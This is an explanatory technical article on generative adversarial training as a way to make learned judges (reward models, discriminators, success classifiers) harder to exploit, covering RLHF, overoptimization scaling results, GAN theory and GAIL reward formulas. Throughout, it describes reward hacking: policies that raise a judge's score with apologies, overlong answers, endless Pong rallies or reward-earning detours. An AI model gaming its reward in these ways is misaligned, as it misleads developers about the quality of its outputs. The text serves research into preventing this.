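# Generative adversarial training for making a learned judge harder to exploit

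## Why a model trained against a learned judge finds its errors

Generative adversarial training trains two models against each other. The generator produces outputs such as pictures or sentences, and the discriminator learns to tell those outputs from genuine examples. Developers update the two in turn, each against the other's current state. Researchers first used the method to get better generators, especially of images, but they could also use it to get a better judge.

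Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers train a second model, called a learned judge, to score a language model's answers. They then use the scores to train the language model. Like any trained model, the judge makes mistakes. If some kind of bad answer gets a high score, training will make that kind of answer more common.

Learned judges have different names depending on their training data. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, a verifier from answers known to be right or wrong, and a discriminator from reference examples contrasted with outputs of the model being trained. The model trained against the judge is called the generator, or the policy if it learns by reinforcement learning (trial and reward rather than imitation). Much of what researchers know about how judges fail comes from reward models.

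### How preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has two stages. In the first, human labellers read a prompt x with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model, give it an output that is a single number R(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x, and fit it to the labellers' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

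P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss

L = −E[log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))]

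where E is the average over the collected comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a lead of 3 adds only about 0.05 to this average. The same pair ranked the wrong way round, with the same gap, adds about 3.05, so the fitting effort goes to the pairs that the model gets wrong.

The judge's training loss covers only pairs in the dataset. A kind of answer that no labeller saw contributes nothing to that loss, so the judge can only score it by extrapolating.

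The second stage trains the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, describes the loop: the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable it would have found the same text, and the optimiser adjusts the policy's weights on the combined result. Written as an objective, the policy π should maximise

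E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average now runs over answers that the policy itself writes, which is the crucial difference from the first stage. π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers; it is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy shifts weight to answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The coefficient β sets the price of that drift. For a given judge the problem has an exact solution:

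π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the judge's score. A small β means trusting the judge a lot.

### What goes wrong when the judge stays fixed

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two with probability 49% each and the third with probability 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is weighted 60% on true acceptability and 40% on a spurious feature, which is so strong in the third answer that it gets the highest score.

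This judge looks accurate on the starting model's own outputs, because it correctly ranks the first answer above the second and the third rarely appears. Suppose the third answer scores 0.1 higher than the first. By the exact solution above, optimising against the judge with β = 0.1 still leaves the third answer about nine times rarer than the first, but with β = 0.02 the third becomes about six times more common. The judge is the same in both cases, and so is its accuracy on the data anyone would have used to test it.

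Part of this problem is distribution shift. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good predictions on one distribution of answers do not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy induces. Training moves the policy towards answers that the judge scores highly, which can include answers it overrates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) accordingly warns that the policy can move towards a region where the reward model is unreliable. Underrating good answers also does damage, but this is less visible because the policy moves away from those answers and nobody sees them.

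Researchers call the result reward hacking. The policy raises the judge's score while the quality that the score is meant to measure stays the same or falls. The hack can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes work from 2020 in which language models produced text that scored very highly under the learned reward but badly with human raters.

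*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across the set of all possible policies, this holds only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant or both put all policies in the same order. There is therefore no general guarantee that a judge is safe to optimise just because it is close to right. Training visits only a few of those policies, however, so the theorem does not imply that any particular run will go wrong.

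### Measuring how far score and quality part

For some years practitioners knew about reward hacking mostly from anecdote, because measuring it requires human labels at every stage of training, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a GPT-3 policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer at almost no cost, they could track both the proxy reward and the gold reward throughout training.

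At first both rose. Then the gold reward levelled off and fell, while the proxy reward went on climbing. The authors found this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy's weights never change and the system simply draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d stands for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

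d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, and d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,

with a and b as fitted constants. Roughly, a measures how much real improvement the early optimisation buys and b how fast the judge's errors eat it up. The best-of-n curve held up in a fair test: the authors had settled on its form with data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted what happened up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

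In these experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty. Raising the penalty coefficient β made the policy stop sooner along the same curve, much as ending the run early would. The authors caution that this result could be sensitive to their settings. A KL penalty therefore limits the policy's exposure to the judge's errors but does not correct them.

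Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy leaving the distribution on which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will extrapolate that longer is better without limit, though past some point it no longer is. They had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have served. This explanation fits the curves well, though the experiment did not isolate it. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would not explain why the gold reward falls rather than flattening out. With such noise, picking answers with high proxy scores would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold reward would still rise, only by less than the proxy suggested.

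These results are old and come from models that are tiny by present standards. The setup also makes the judge look better than it should in one respect, since the gold model is itself a reward model and may share some of the proxies' mistakes. It doesn't measure people's real intentions. The paper adds that its policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that stronger ones might break the trend. Even so, the basic pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

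*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, to test how much additional data protects a judge. In its theory, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation should bring no further gain. In the experiments, the best gold reward tracked √log M closely as M went from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M by about 40%. The exact form of this growth is less certain than its slowness, since plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, but under either form, collecting more comparisons of the same kind hardens a judge slowly.

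The theory assumes that someone picks the pairs for labelling in advance, without any information about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, where earlier results guide the choice of the next pairs, to future work.

### A judge with out-of-date training data

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) provided evidence, five years before the gold-model experiments, that the choice of data matters as well as the amount. Its agents were trained to play Atari games and control simulated robots without seeing the game score or any other built-in reward. Instead, people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour. A reward predictor, which scored each clip by summing the predicted rewards over its frames, learned from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss, and the agent trained on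 the predictor's output. All three processes ran at the same time, so people kept comparing clips of the agent's latest behaviour and the predictor kept changing.

The researchers then removed parts of the system one by one. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

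The labels in this test came from a program that read the true game score, so they contained no human error. The predictor still went wrong because the labels all described an agent that had barely begun to learn. A beginner at Pong concedes many points and rarely wins one, so the early clips probably held plenty of information about conceding and very little about scoring. Christiano and colleagues explain more generally that the distribution of situations shifts as the agent improves, that a predictor fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward, and that an agent maximising this part can behave bizarrely. They concluded that feedback has to be collected throughout training.

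However, interweaving requires new labels from outside every time the judge is refreshed. It is also only a partial fix, as work cited in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) shows that the problem persists when developers repeat the whole RLHF cycle.

### The proposal of 2016

A year before the Pong result, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested a more aggressive way of keeping a judge up to date. The paper, a research agenda that covers reward hacking among other topics, describes the relation between a learning system and its reward as adversarial and lopsided, because the system may be very capable and keeps searching for weaknesses, while the reward stays as its designers wrote it even when the system exploits it.

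"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes adversarial reward functions, in which the reward function is itself an agent. It would explore the environment and search for situations that the learning system rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. The paper suggests that such a reward function might be much harder to fool, and likens the scheme to generative adversarial networks (GANs), the pairs of competing models with which adversarial training began. It adds that the checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent trying to collect the reward, but does not explain what that sense is.

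The paper that proposed this idea did not implement it. It describes the idea in one paragraph in a list of possible approaches, and the experiments it proposes for reward hacking instead use environments with a "delusion box", in which an agent can distort its own perceptions to appear successful. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out the lack of an implementation in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, and add that relying on human annotators in the way the proposal suggests would be expensive and difficult.

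The comparison with GANs holds only in part, because the two methods differ in how they label examples and in what they are for. In the 2016 scheme, a human decides whether a suspicious case is really bad, whereas a GAN automatically counts reference examples as good and the generator's outputs as bad. This makes a GAN's judge very easy to retrain, since no one has to label new outputs, but the judge learns to measure resemblance to the reference examples, which may not be what its developers care about. People usually train a GAN to get the generator, so the discriminator only has to be useful during training. Someone worried about reward hacking needs the judge itself to be good, including on outputs that its training partner never produced.

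Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a better reward model can in principle solve problems of this kind. They said that whether this also works in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions about reward modelling, and possibly its greatest weakness. Adversarial retraining is a direct attempt to answer that question, and researchers have tried it on images, robots and language models. Does retraining a judge against the model that exploits it make the judge reliable, and if so, on which outputs?

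## What the game between generator and discriminator computes

How far retraining can make a judge reliable depends on what the judge's score measures. For GANs there is an exact answer, at least in theory. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method by comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side has to improve as the other does, until nobody can tell the fake notes from the real ones.

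### The objective and the algorithm

The generator G is a neural network that turns random noise z into an output G(z), such as a picture. The discriminator D takes an output y and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y is a genuine example and not the generator's work. Let p be the distribution of the reference data and q the distribution of the generator's outputs. The two networks compete over the quantity

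V(D, G) = E_p[log D(y)] + E_q[log(1 − D(y))]

where E_p is the average over reference examples and E_q the average over the generator's outputs. Neither term can exceed zero. V comes close to zero when D gives nearly 1 to every reference example and nearly 0 to everything from the generator, so training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum or "minimax" game.

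One round of training goes like this:

1. Feed a batch of random noise through the generator to get m fresh outputs, and draw m reference examples.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises V on these 2m items.
3. Go through the first two steps k times in all.
4. Feed new noise through the generator and adjust the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers V. The discriminator's weights stay fixed in this step, but the gradient passes through them, so the generator's update depends on which small changes to each output would raise its score.

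Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, meaning one discriminator step per generator step, which requires the least computation. Ideally the discriminator would train to completion before every generator step, but that would take far too long, and the discriminator would overfit a finite dataset. A few steps keep the discriminator close to optimal as long as the generator changes slowly.

The negatives (the examples that count as fake) always come from the current generator. The older technique of noise-contrastive estimation also trains a model by contrasting data with noise, but its noise distribution never changes. Its negatives soon become too easy to tell from data, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a small part of the data.

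The generator's half of the objective provides little training signal early on, when the generator's outputs are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Discriminators usually compute D = σ(d), where σ is the same squeezing function as in the Bradley–Terry model and d is an unbounded score called the logit. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to d is −D, so an output with D = 0.01 produces a slope of only 0.01 in size, and the worst outputs give the weakest training signal. The 2014 paper's remedy is to have the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which is called the non-saturating loss. Its slope is 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same output, so the signal is strongest where the generator is worst. Both versions push the logit upwards and have the same resting point.

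### The best discriminator for a given generator

Suppose the generator stays fixed and the discriminator can be any function at all. V is then a sum over possible outputs, and D can take its best value at each y separately, by maximising

p(y) · log D(y) + q(y) · log(1 − D(y))

Setting the derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), to zero gives

D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

If someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to show a reference example or a generated output, then by Bayes' rule D*(y) is the probability that y came from the reference data. Rearranging the formula gives D*/(1 − D*) = p/q, so the best discriminator's logit is log(p/q), the logarithm of how many times more common y is in the reference data than among the generator's outputs.

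Putting D* back into V shows what the generator is minimising:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their equal mixture, (p + q)/2. It is zero when p and q are identical and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. A generator always trained against the best discriminator would therefore be reducing the JSD between its distribution and the reference distribution, and at the minimum D* would equal ½ on everything that either distribution produces.

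Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the process reaches this point if the discriminator is optimal in every round and training adjusts the distribution q directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs gives a similar condition for convergence, that both players can be updated "directly in function space". Real training adjusts the weights of two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge in the 2014 paper that their guarantees don't carry over to this case, and they rely on the fact that neural networks tend to work well anyway.

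### An example with three kinds of answer

Consider a language model that can give a detailed answer, a brief answer or an exploit, such as an answer padded with apologies because an earlier reward model overrated them. The reference answers are 70% detailed and 30% brief, and none of them is an exploit. The best discriminator depends on what the generator is doing at the time:

| | Detailed | Brief | Exploit |
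|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data, p | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generator at the start, q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Best discriminator at the start, D* | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Generator after matching the reference, q | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Best discriminator after the match, D* | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Generator after overshooting, q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Best discriminator after the overshoot, D* | 0.44 | 0.75 | undefined |

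At the start, half of the model's answers are exploits. The discriminator gives them a score of zero, as a developer worried about reward hacking would want. It gives the detailed answer the highest score because the model produces that answer too rarely.

If the model overshoots and gives detailed answers 90% of the time, the ranking flips. The brief answer now scores 0.75 and the detailed one 0.44, although neither answer has changed. A score of 0.75 means that the answer is three times as common in the reference data as in the model's output. The score therefore compares how common an answer is in the two sources, and it depends on quality only through the choice of reference data. If the reference answers contain a common mistake, the discriminator will reward the model for making that mistake as often as they do. An excellent answer of a kind that never appears in the reference data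 would score zero, the same as the exploit.

The exploit's column shows a different problem. Once the model has stopped producing exploits, p and q are both zero there and the formula becomes 0/0. According to the proof in the 2014 paper, the discriminator need not be defined on outputs that neither side produces. A real network will still return a score for an exploit, and that score may well stay low for a while. But no term in the network's loss depends on it any more, and the weights keep changing for other reasons. If the score drifts above 0.5, the generator can lower its own loss by producing the exploit again. The exploit then reappears among the negatives, and the next updates push its score back down. The alternation can therefore repair the judge while it runs, but if a developer freezes the judge just after the exploit has disappeared, any flaw in the judge at that point will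 remain.

### What "reliable" could mean

Even a perfectly successful GAN ends with a discriminator that gives 0.5 to everything in the data, so its scores can't show which of two answers is better. This matters to developers who want to use the discriminator as a judge, though those who discard it after training can ignore it.

*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is hard to avoid. Suppose the generator already matches the data but the discriminator still scores some outputs above others. Only the discriminator's score drives the generator, so the generator will move towards the high-scoring outputs and away from the data. It can only keep matching the data if the discriminator scores all outputs equally.

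Their solution adds a term to the generator's objective to counterbalance the discriminator. If that term rewards the generator for variety (more precisely, for the entropy of q), the best discriminator gives each output a penalty of −log p(y) plus a constant. It therefore still reflects how common each output is in the reference data, even after the generator has matched that data. Work on imitation learning has used a related idea to extract a reward from a discriminator. The entropy is difficult to compute for a neural generator, so Dai and colleagues have to approximate it. The method also leaves the penalty for the exploit largely undetermined. For outputs that never occur in the data, they can prove only that this part of the penalty is at least as high as for outputs that do occur, and it may be equal. They call this a "weak" discriminator of what belongs to the data.

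It therefore helps to keep apart three things that a developer might want:

- **A useful training signal.** The judge's score moves the current generator in a good direction, and the next round replaces the judge anyway.
- **A judge that stays reliable when frozen.** Its scores remain accurate while a policy trains against it or while someone uses it to select outputs, with no further updates.
- **A judge that is reusable on a different policy.** It gives sensible scores to a model with other habits and other mistakes than the one it was trained with.

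The theory of GANs is about the training signal. It gives some reason for caution about freezing, even for a discriminator with no errors at all. Since the best logit is d = log(p/q), the reference distribution can be written as

p(y) = q(y) · exp(d(y))

This is the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem in RLHF, with the current generator as the starting model, the logit as the reward and β = 1. A policy that starts from q and trains to the optimum against the frozen logit reaches p only when β = 1. With a smaller β, it overshoots. In the three-answer example, β = 0.5 gives 89% detailed answers where the reference has 70%, and β = 0.1 gives almost nothing else. A discriminator that was still learning would correct this by giving detailed answers lower scores once the policy produced too many of them.

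### Selecting outputs with a frozen discriminator

Several groups have reused the discriminator after GAN training, which gives some evidence of how reliable frozen discriminators are. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) suggests several reasons why the discriminator may still hold useful information, even though the generator should already have absorbed it during training. Real networks don't meet the theory's assumptions, developers may stop training too early, and producing a distribution may be harder than detecting flaws in another model's version of it.

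Their method holds the generator fixed, trains the discriminator somewhat further, and then uses exp(d) as an estimate of p/q to decide at random which outputs to keep. An output whose ratio is half the largest one seen has a 50% chance of being kept. The strict rule would have discarded nearly all the generated samples, since 98.9% of them had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept. The authors therefore loosened it with an adjustable constant.

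On a toy dataset with 25 clusters of points, the selection raised the share of generated points that landed near a cluster from 70% to 90%, and no clusters were lost. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it raised the Inception Score from 62.36 to 76.08. This score is high when a pretrained image classifier recognises individual pictures confidently and finds many different classes among them. Because the classifier is also a learned judge, a higher score does not necessarily mean that the pictures look better to people, but the paper also reports that the pictures with the highest acceptance probabilities were visibly better than those with the lowest.

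In another variant of the toy experiment, Azadi and colleagues skipped the extra training and kept every point that scored above a fixed cut-off. This gave the largest share of good points of any variant, but the points came from only 4 of the 25 clusters, a more worrying result for anyone who wants to maximise a discriminator's score. It fits the interpretation of the score as a ratio, because a cut-off keeps what the generator produces too rarely and discards the rest, including good outputs.

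Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a different selection rule with the same ratio and found that the accuracy of the discriminator's probabilities matters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, selection with the raw scores raised a standard GAN's Inception Score from 2.88 to 3.11. Selection with a discriminator recalibrated on held-out examples raised it to 3.38, and recalibration helped in every case they tried. They remark that a discriminator with distorted probabilities may still be good enough to train a GAN. A useful training signal is therefore easier to get than a frozen judge with accurate probabilities.

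*Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* also notes that the discriminator need only be accurate on real data and on the generator's own samples, because the selection method never applies it to anything else. This limits what all this evidence can show, because filtering a fixed generator is a mild test without the distribution shift that reinforcement learning brings.

Selection is imperfect even within these limits. *Adding A Filter Based on The Discriminator to Improve Unconditional Text Generation* (2020) observes that a real discriminator only approximates D*, so the filtered text still differs from the reference text. It suggests training another discriminator to detect the remaining difference and filtering again, which brings back a form of the alternation.

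### Optimising against a frozen discriminator

Other methods optimize harder against the discriminator by following its gradient. Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, searched for noise inputs that were plausible and whose outputs the discriminator scored well. With a GAN and discriminator that others had trained, and no extra training, this raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 8.22 to 9.09. The search can only find pictures the generator can make, so it cannot recover kinds of pictures in the reference data that the generator never produces.

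That restriction also seems to offer some protection. In *Refining Deep Generative Models via Discriminator Gradient Flow*, Ansari, Ang and Soh (2020) first tried to improve pictures by changing their pixels step by step according to the frozen discriminator. The discriminator's estimate described the original pictures, so it became more out of date with every step. Errors accumulated, and visible artefacts appeared. They then searched over the generator's noise inputs instead, which worked much better.

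Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021) found a similar limit in medical imaging. In *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training*, they trained a network to outline the parts of the heart on MRI scans, and a discriminator that compared its outlines with hand-drawn ones. For each new scan, they froze the discriminator and adjusted a small network in front of the main one until the outline looked realistic. With 50 adjustment steps, the average overlap with the correct outline rose from 71.2 to 72.4 out of 100. With more than about 100 steps, the outlines got worse. They attributed this to overfitting, and it resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models. The discriminator also did not penalise realistic-looking outlines that did not fit the scan, because its only input was the outline.

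Valvano and colleagues had to prepare their discriminator for reuse after training. They describe three states in which a discriminator can finish training. It may output 0.5 for the generator's good outputs while still detecting bad ones, it may output 0.5 for everything because it has lost the ability to detect bad outputs, or it may have memorised the real examples and reject everything else. Only a discriminator in the first state is worth keeping. To get one, they kept adding deliberately damaged outlines to the negative examples until the end of training, a technique they call "fake anchors", and constrained the discriminator to change smoothly.

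In the three-answer example, suppose the generator has matched the reference, but 10% of the negatives are anchors, which here are exploits that the developer adds by hand. The negatives are then 63% detailed, 27% brief and 10% exploits. The best discriminator still gives 0 to the exploit, and it gives 0.53 to both kinds of genuine answer, so the balance between them doesn't change. This only works for exploits that somebody thought to include, and the measured benefit was small. Smoothness constraints and anchors together raised the average overlap from 70.0 to 71.2 before any adjustment at test time.

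### Judging a different generator

The best evidence on reuse comes from Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), who held tournaments between generators and discriminators in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*. They trained several GANs to produce pictures of house numbers, saved 20 snapshots of each during training, and had the frozen discriminators judge generators they had never trained against. A chess-style rating system turned the results into a score for each generator. The ranking of the finished models broadly agreed with a standard measure of image quality and with the researchers' own impressions. The ranking was reasonable even for a model that was not a GAN and made different kinds of mistakes.

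So frozen discriminators can transfer. But the ratings pooled results from 20 to 60 discriminators, which hides the faults of any single one. Also, no generator was training against the pool.

The same study found cases where discriminators judged poorly. In a toy task, discriminators saved after the generator had reached near-perfect performance no longer gave useful judgements, as the theory predicts. Discriminators trained against ten past versions of the generator could still judge earlier outputs, an early sign that replaying old negatives helps. Olsson and colleagues also tested distorted photographs, because a discriminator learns only to decide which of two distributions a picture resembles more, and so may not label an unfamiliar picture as fake. The discriminators were extremely sensitive to random noise, perhaps because generators produce something similar early in training. Yet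 pictures completely covered by black rectangles scored only slightly worse than pictures that had only been lightened, a weakness that a generator could easily exploit.

*Discriminator optimal transport* (2019) claims that any trained discriminator can improve the samples of any trained generator whose outputs are of the type the discriminator accepts. Ansari and colleagues tried this directly, using one GAN's discriminator on a different model as though the two models had the same distribution. It worked "to a limited extent".

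They got better pictures by adding a correction. If q₁ is the distribution of the generator that the discriminator was trained with and q₂ that of the new model, then

q₂/p = (q₁/p) · (q₂/q₁)

The old discriminator supplies the first factor. To estimate the second, the researchers copied the old discriminator and trained the copy to tell the two generators' outputs apart. Work they cite helps explain why this is better than one big comparison. A classifier can easily separate two very different distributions while estimating their ratio badly, so near-perfect accuracy on crude negatives is weak evidence that a judge's scores are right. However, the correction requires samples from the new generator, and a policy in training becomes a new generator with every update.

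## Using a discriminator as the reward in reinforcement learning

A GAN's generator learns from a gradient that passes through the discriminator into the generator's outputs. This doesn't work for a robot that acts in steps, because each action changes the world and the training program cannot differentiate through those changes. Researchers therefore use the discriminator's score as a reward. The robot tries different actions, and training adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to high scores more likely.

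### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the standard method of this kind, known as GAIL. It starts from recordings of an expert performing a task. The learner can't ask the expert for more, and the task provides no reward. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each situation. But a small mistake can take the learner into situations that the expert never faced, where it makes bigger mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward from the expert's behaviour and training a policy on it, but many versions are slow because they rerun reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward.

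GAIL instead makes small updates to both models in turn. The discriminator judges pairs (s, a), where s is the state of the world and a is the action taken in it. The distribution p describes how often each pair occurs when the expert is in control, and q describes the same for the policy. One round goes like this:

1. Run the current policy and record the pairs that occur.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights slightly so that it better separates these pairs from the expert's.
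3. Turn the discriminator's output for each recorded pair into a reward. For each action, add up the rewards from that point on, counting later ones slightly less.
4. Make actions with high totals more likely, subject to a limit on how far the policy may move in one round.

If the discriminator were the best possible in every round, the policy would reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between q and p, as a GAN's generator does. Only one policy produces any given q, so a policy whose q matches p behaves like the expert.

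Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few recordings. With a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note that GAIL can learn most of these tasks from 200 recorded expert steps, but that the policy may need as many as 25 million practice steps of its own.

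These results are about the policy, and Ho and Ermon claim little for the discriminator. They describe it as a "local cost function" that guides the policy from its current position. The limit in step 4 helps because it keeps the policy close to the behaviour the discriminator was just trained on. Even close to that behaviour, the scores can be unsteady. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an experiment that paused a policy's updates but kept training its discriminator. It reports that the rewards had high variance even though the policy's behaviour had stopped changing.

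### Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

Developers have used three formulas for the reward. If D is the discriminator's estimate that a pair came from the expert, and the discriminator is the best possible one, they work out as follows:

| Reward | In terms of p and q | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −log(1 + q/p) | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + p/q) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
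| log D − log(1 − D) | log(p/q) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

GAIL uses −log(1 − D). The difference log D − log(1 − D) is the discriminator's logit, and it has the simplest interpretation. Its average over the policy's own behaviour is

E_q[log(p/q)] = −KL(q‖p)

so a policy that takes small steps to raise this reward, with an optimal discriminator at each step, is reducing the KL divergence from p. The discriminator has to keep up, though, since a policy can overshoot against a frozen one.

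KL(q‖p) penalizes a policy far more for doing things the expert never does than for missing some of what the expert does. Suppose the expert has two equally common ways of doing a task. A policy that copies only one has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, while a policy that sometimes does something the expert never does has an infinite divergence. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with maximum-likelihood training, which makes a model with limited capacity cover everything in the data, even if it then produces a lot of nonsense in between. An objective that penalizes nonsense more than lost variety is reasonable for somebody worried about exploits.

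All three formulas rank pairs in the same order, but the choice between them matters more when episodes vary in length. Many tasks end when the robot reaches its goal or falls over, and the usual implementations give no reward after that. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it rewards the policy for every extra step, whatever the discriminator has learned.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator for this second policy gives D = 0.5 to the move from 1 to 2, D = 0 to the move back, and D = 2/3 to the move to the goal, so the rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before it, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. A detour would still earn more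 once the policy matched the expert perfectly. Both of the expert's moves would then have D = 0.5 and earn 0.69, so the direct route would earn 1.38 and a detour at least 2.04.

The formula log D has the opposite fault. The reward is negative at every step, so a policy may do best by ending the episode quickly, for instance by falling over. The logit can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily identifies the policy's behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the policy again often learns to end the episode early.

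Kostrikov and colleagues address this by having the discriminator score the end of an episode too. They treat the end as a state in which the agent remains forever, add it to both the expert's and the policy's data, and learn a reward for it. In their tests with a simulated robot arm, a policy given 600 human demonstrations failed completely when the reward was −log(1 − D) and this correction was left out. With their full method, which uses the logit as the reward, the policy quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

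They also replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 and trained a one-legged hopping robot on −log(1 − D), which then gave a reward of 0.69 for every step the robot survived. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, although the judge had learned nothing. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a good judge from a good policy. Researchers are still working on the choice of reward formula, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better ones.

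### Success classifiers and the states that fool them

Demonstrations of a task are often hard to produce, but photographs of the finished task are easy to take. A developer can collect such photographs, train a classifier to recognise success, and use the logarithm of its estimated probability of success as the reward. The classifier is then a learned judge, and it suffers from reward hacking because the policy finds states unlike any in the training data that the classifier wrongly classifies as successful.

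*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) used adversarial training against this problem. Its method, VICE, trains a classifier with the user's success examples as positives. Each round, VICE runs the policy, adds the visited states as negatives, retrains the classifier, and updates the policy. If the policy keeps returning to a state that fools the classifier, that state is repeatedly added to the negatives and its score falls.

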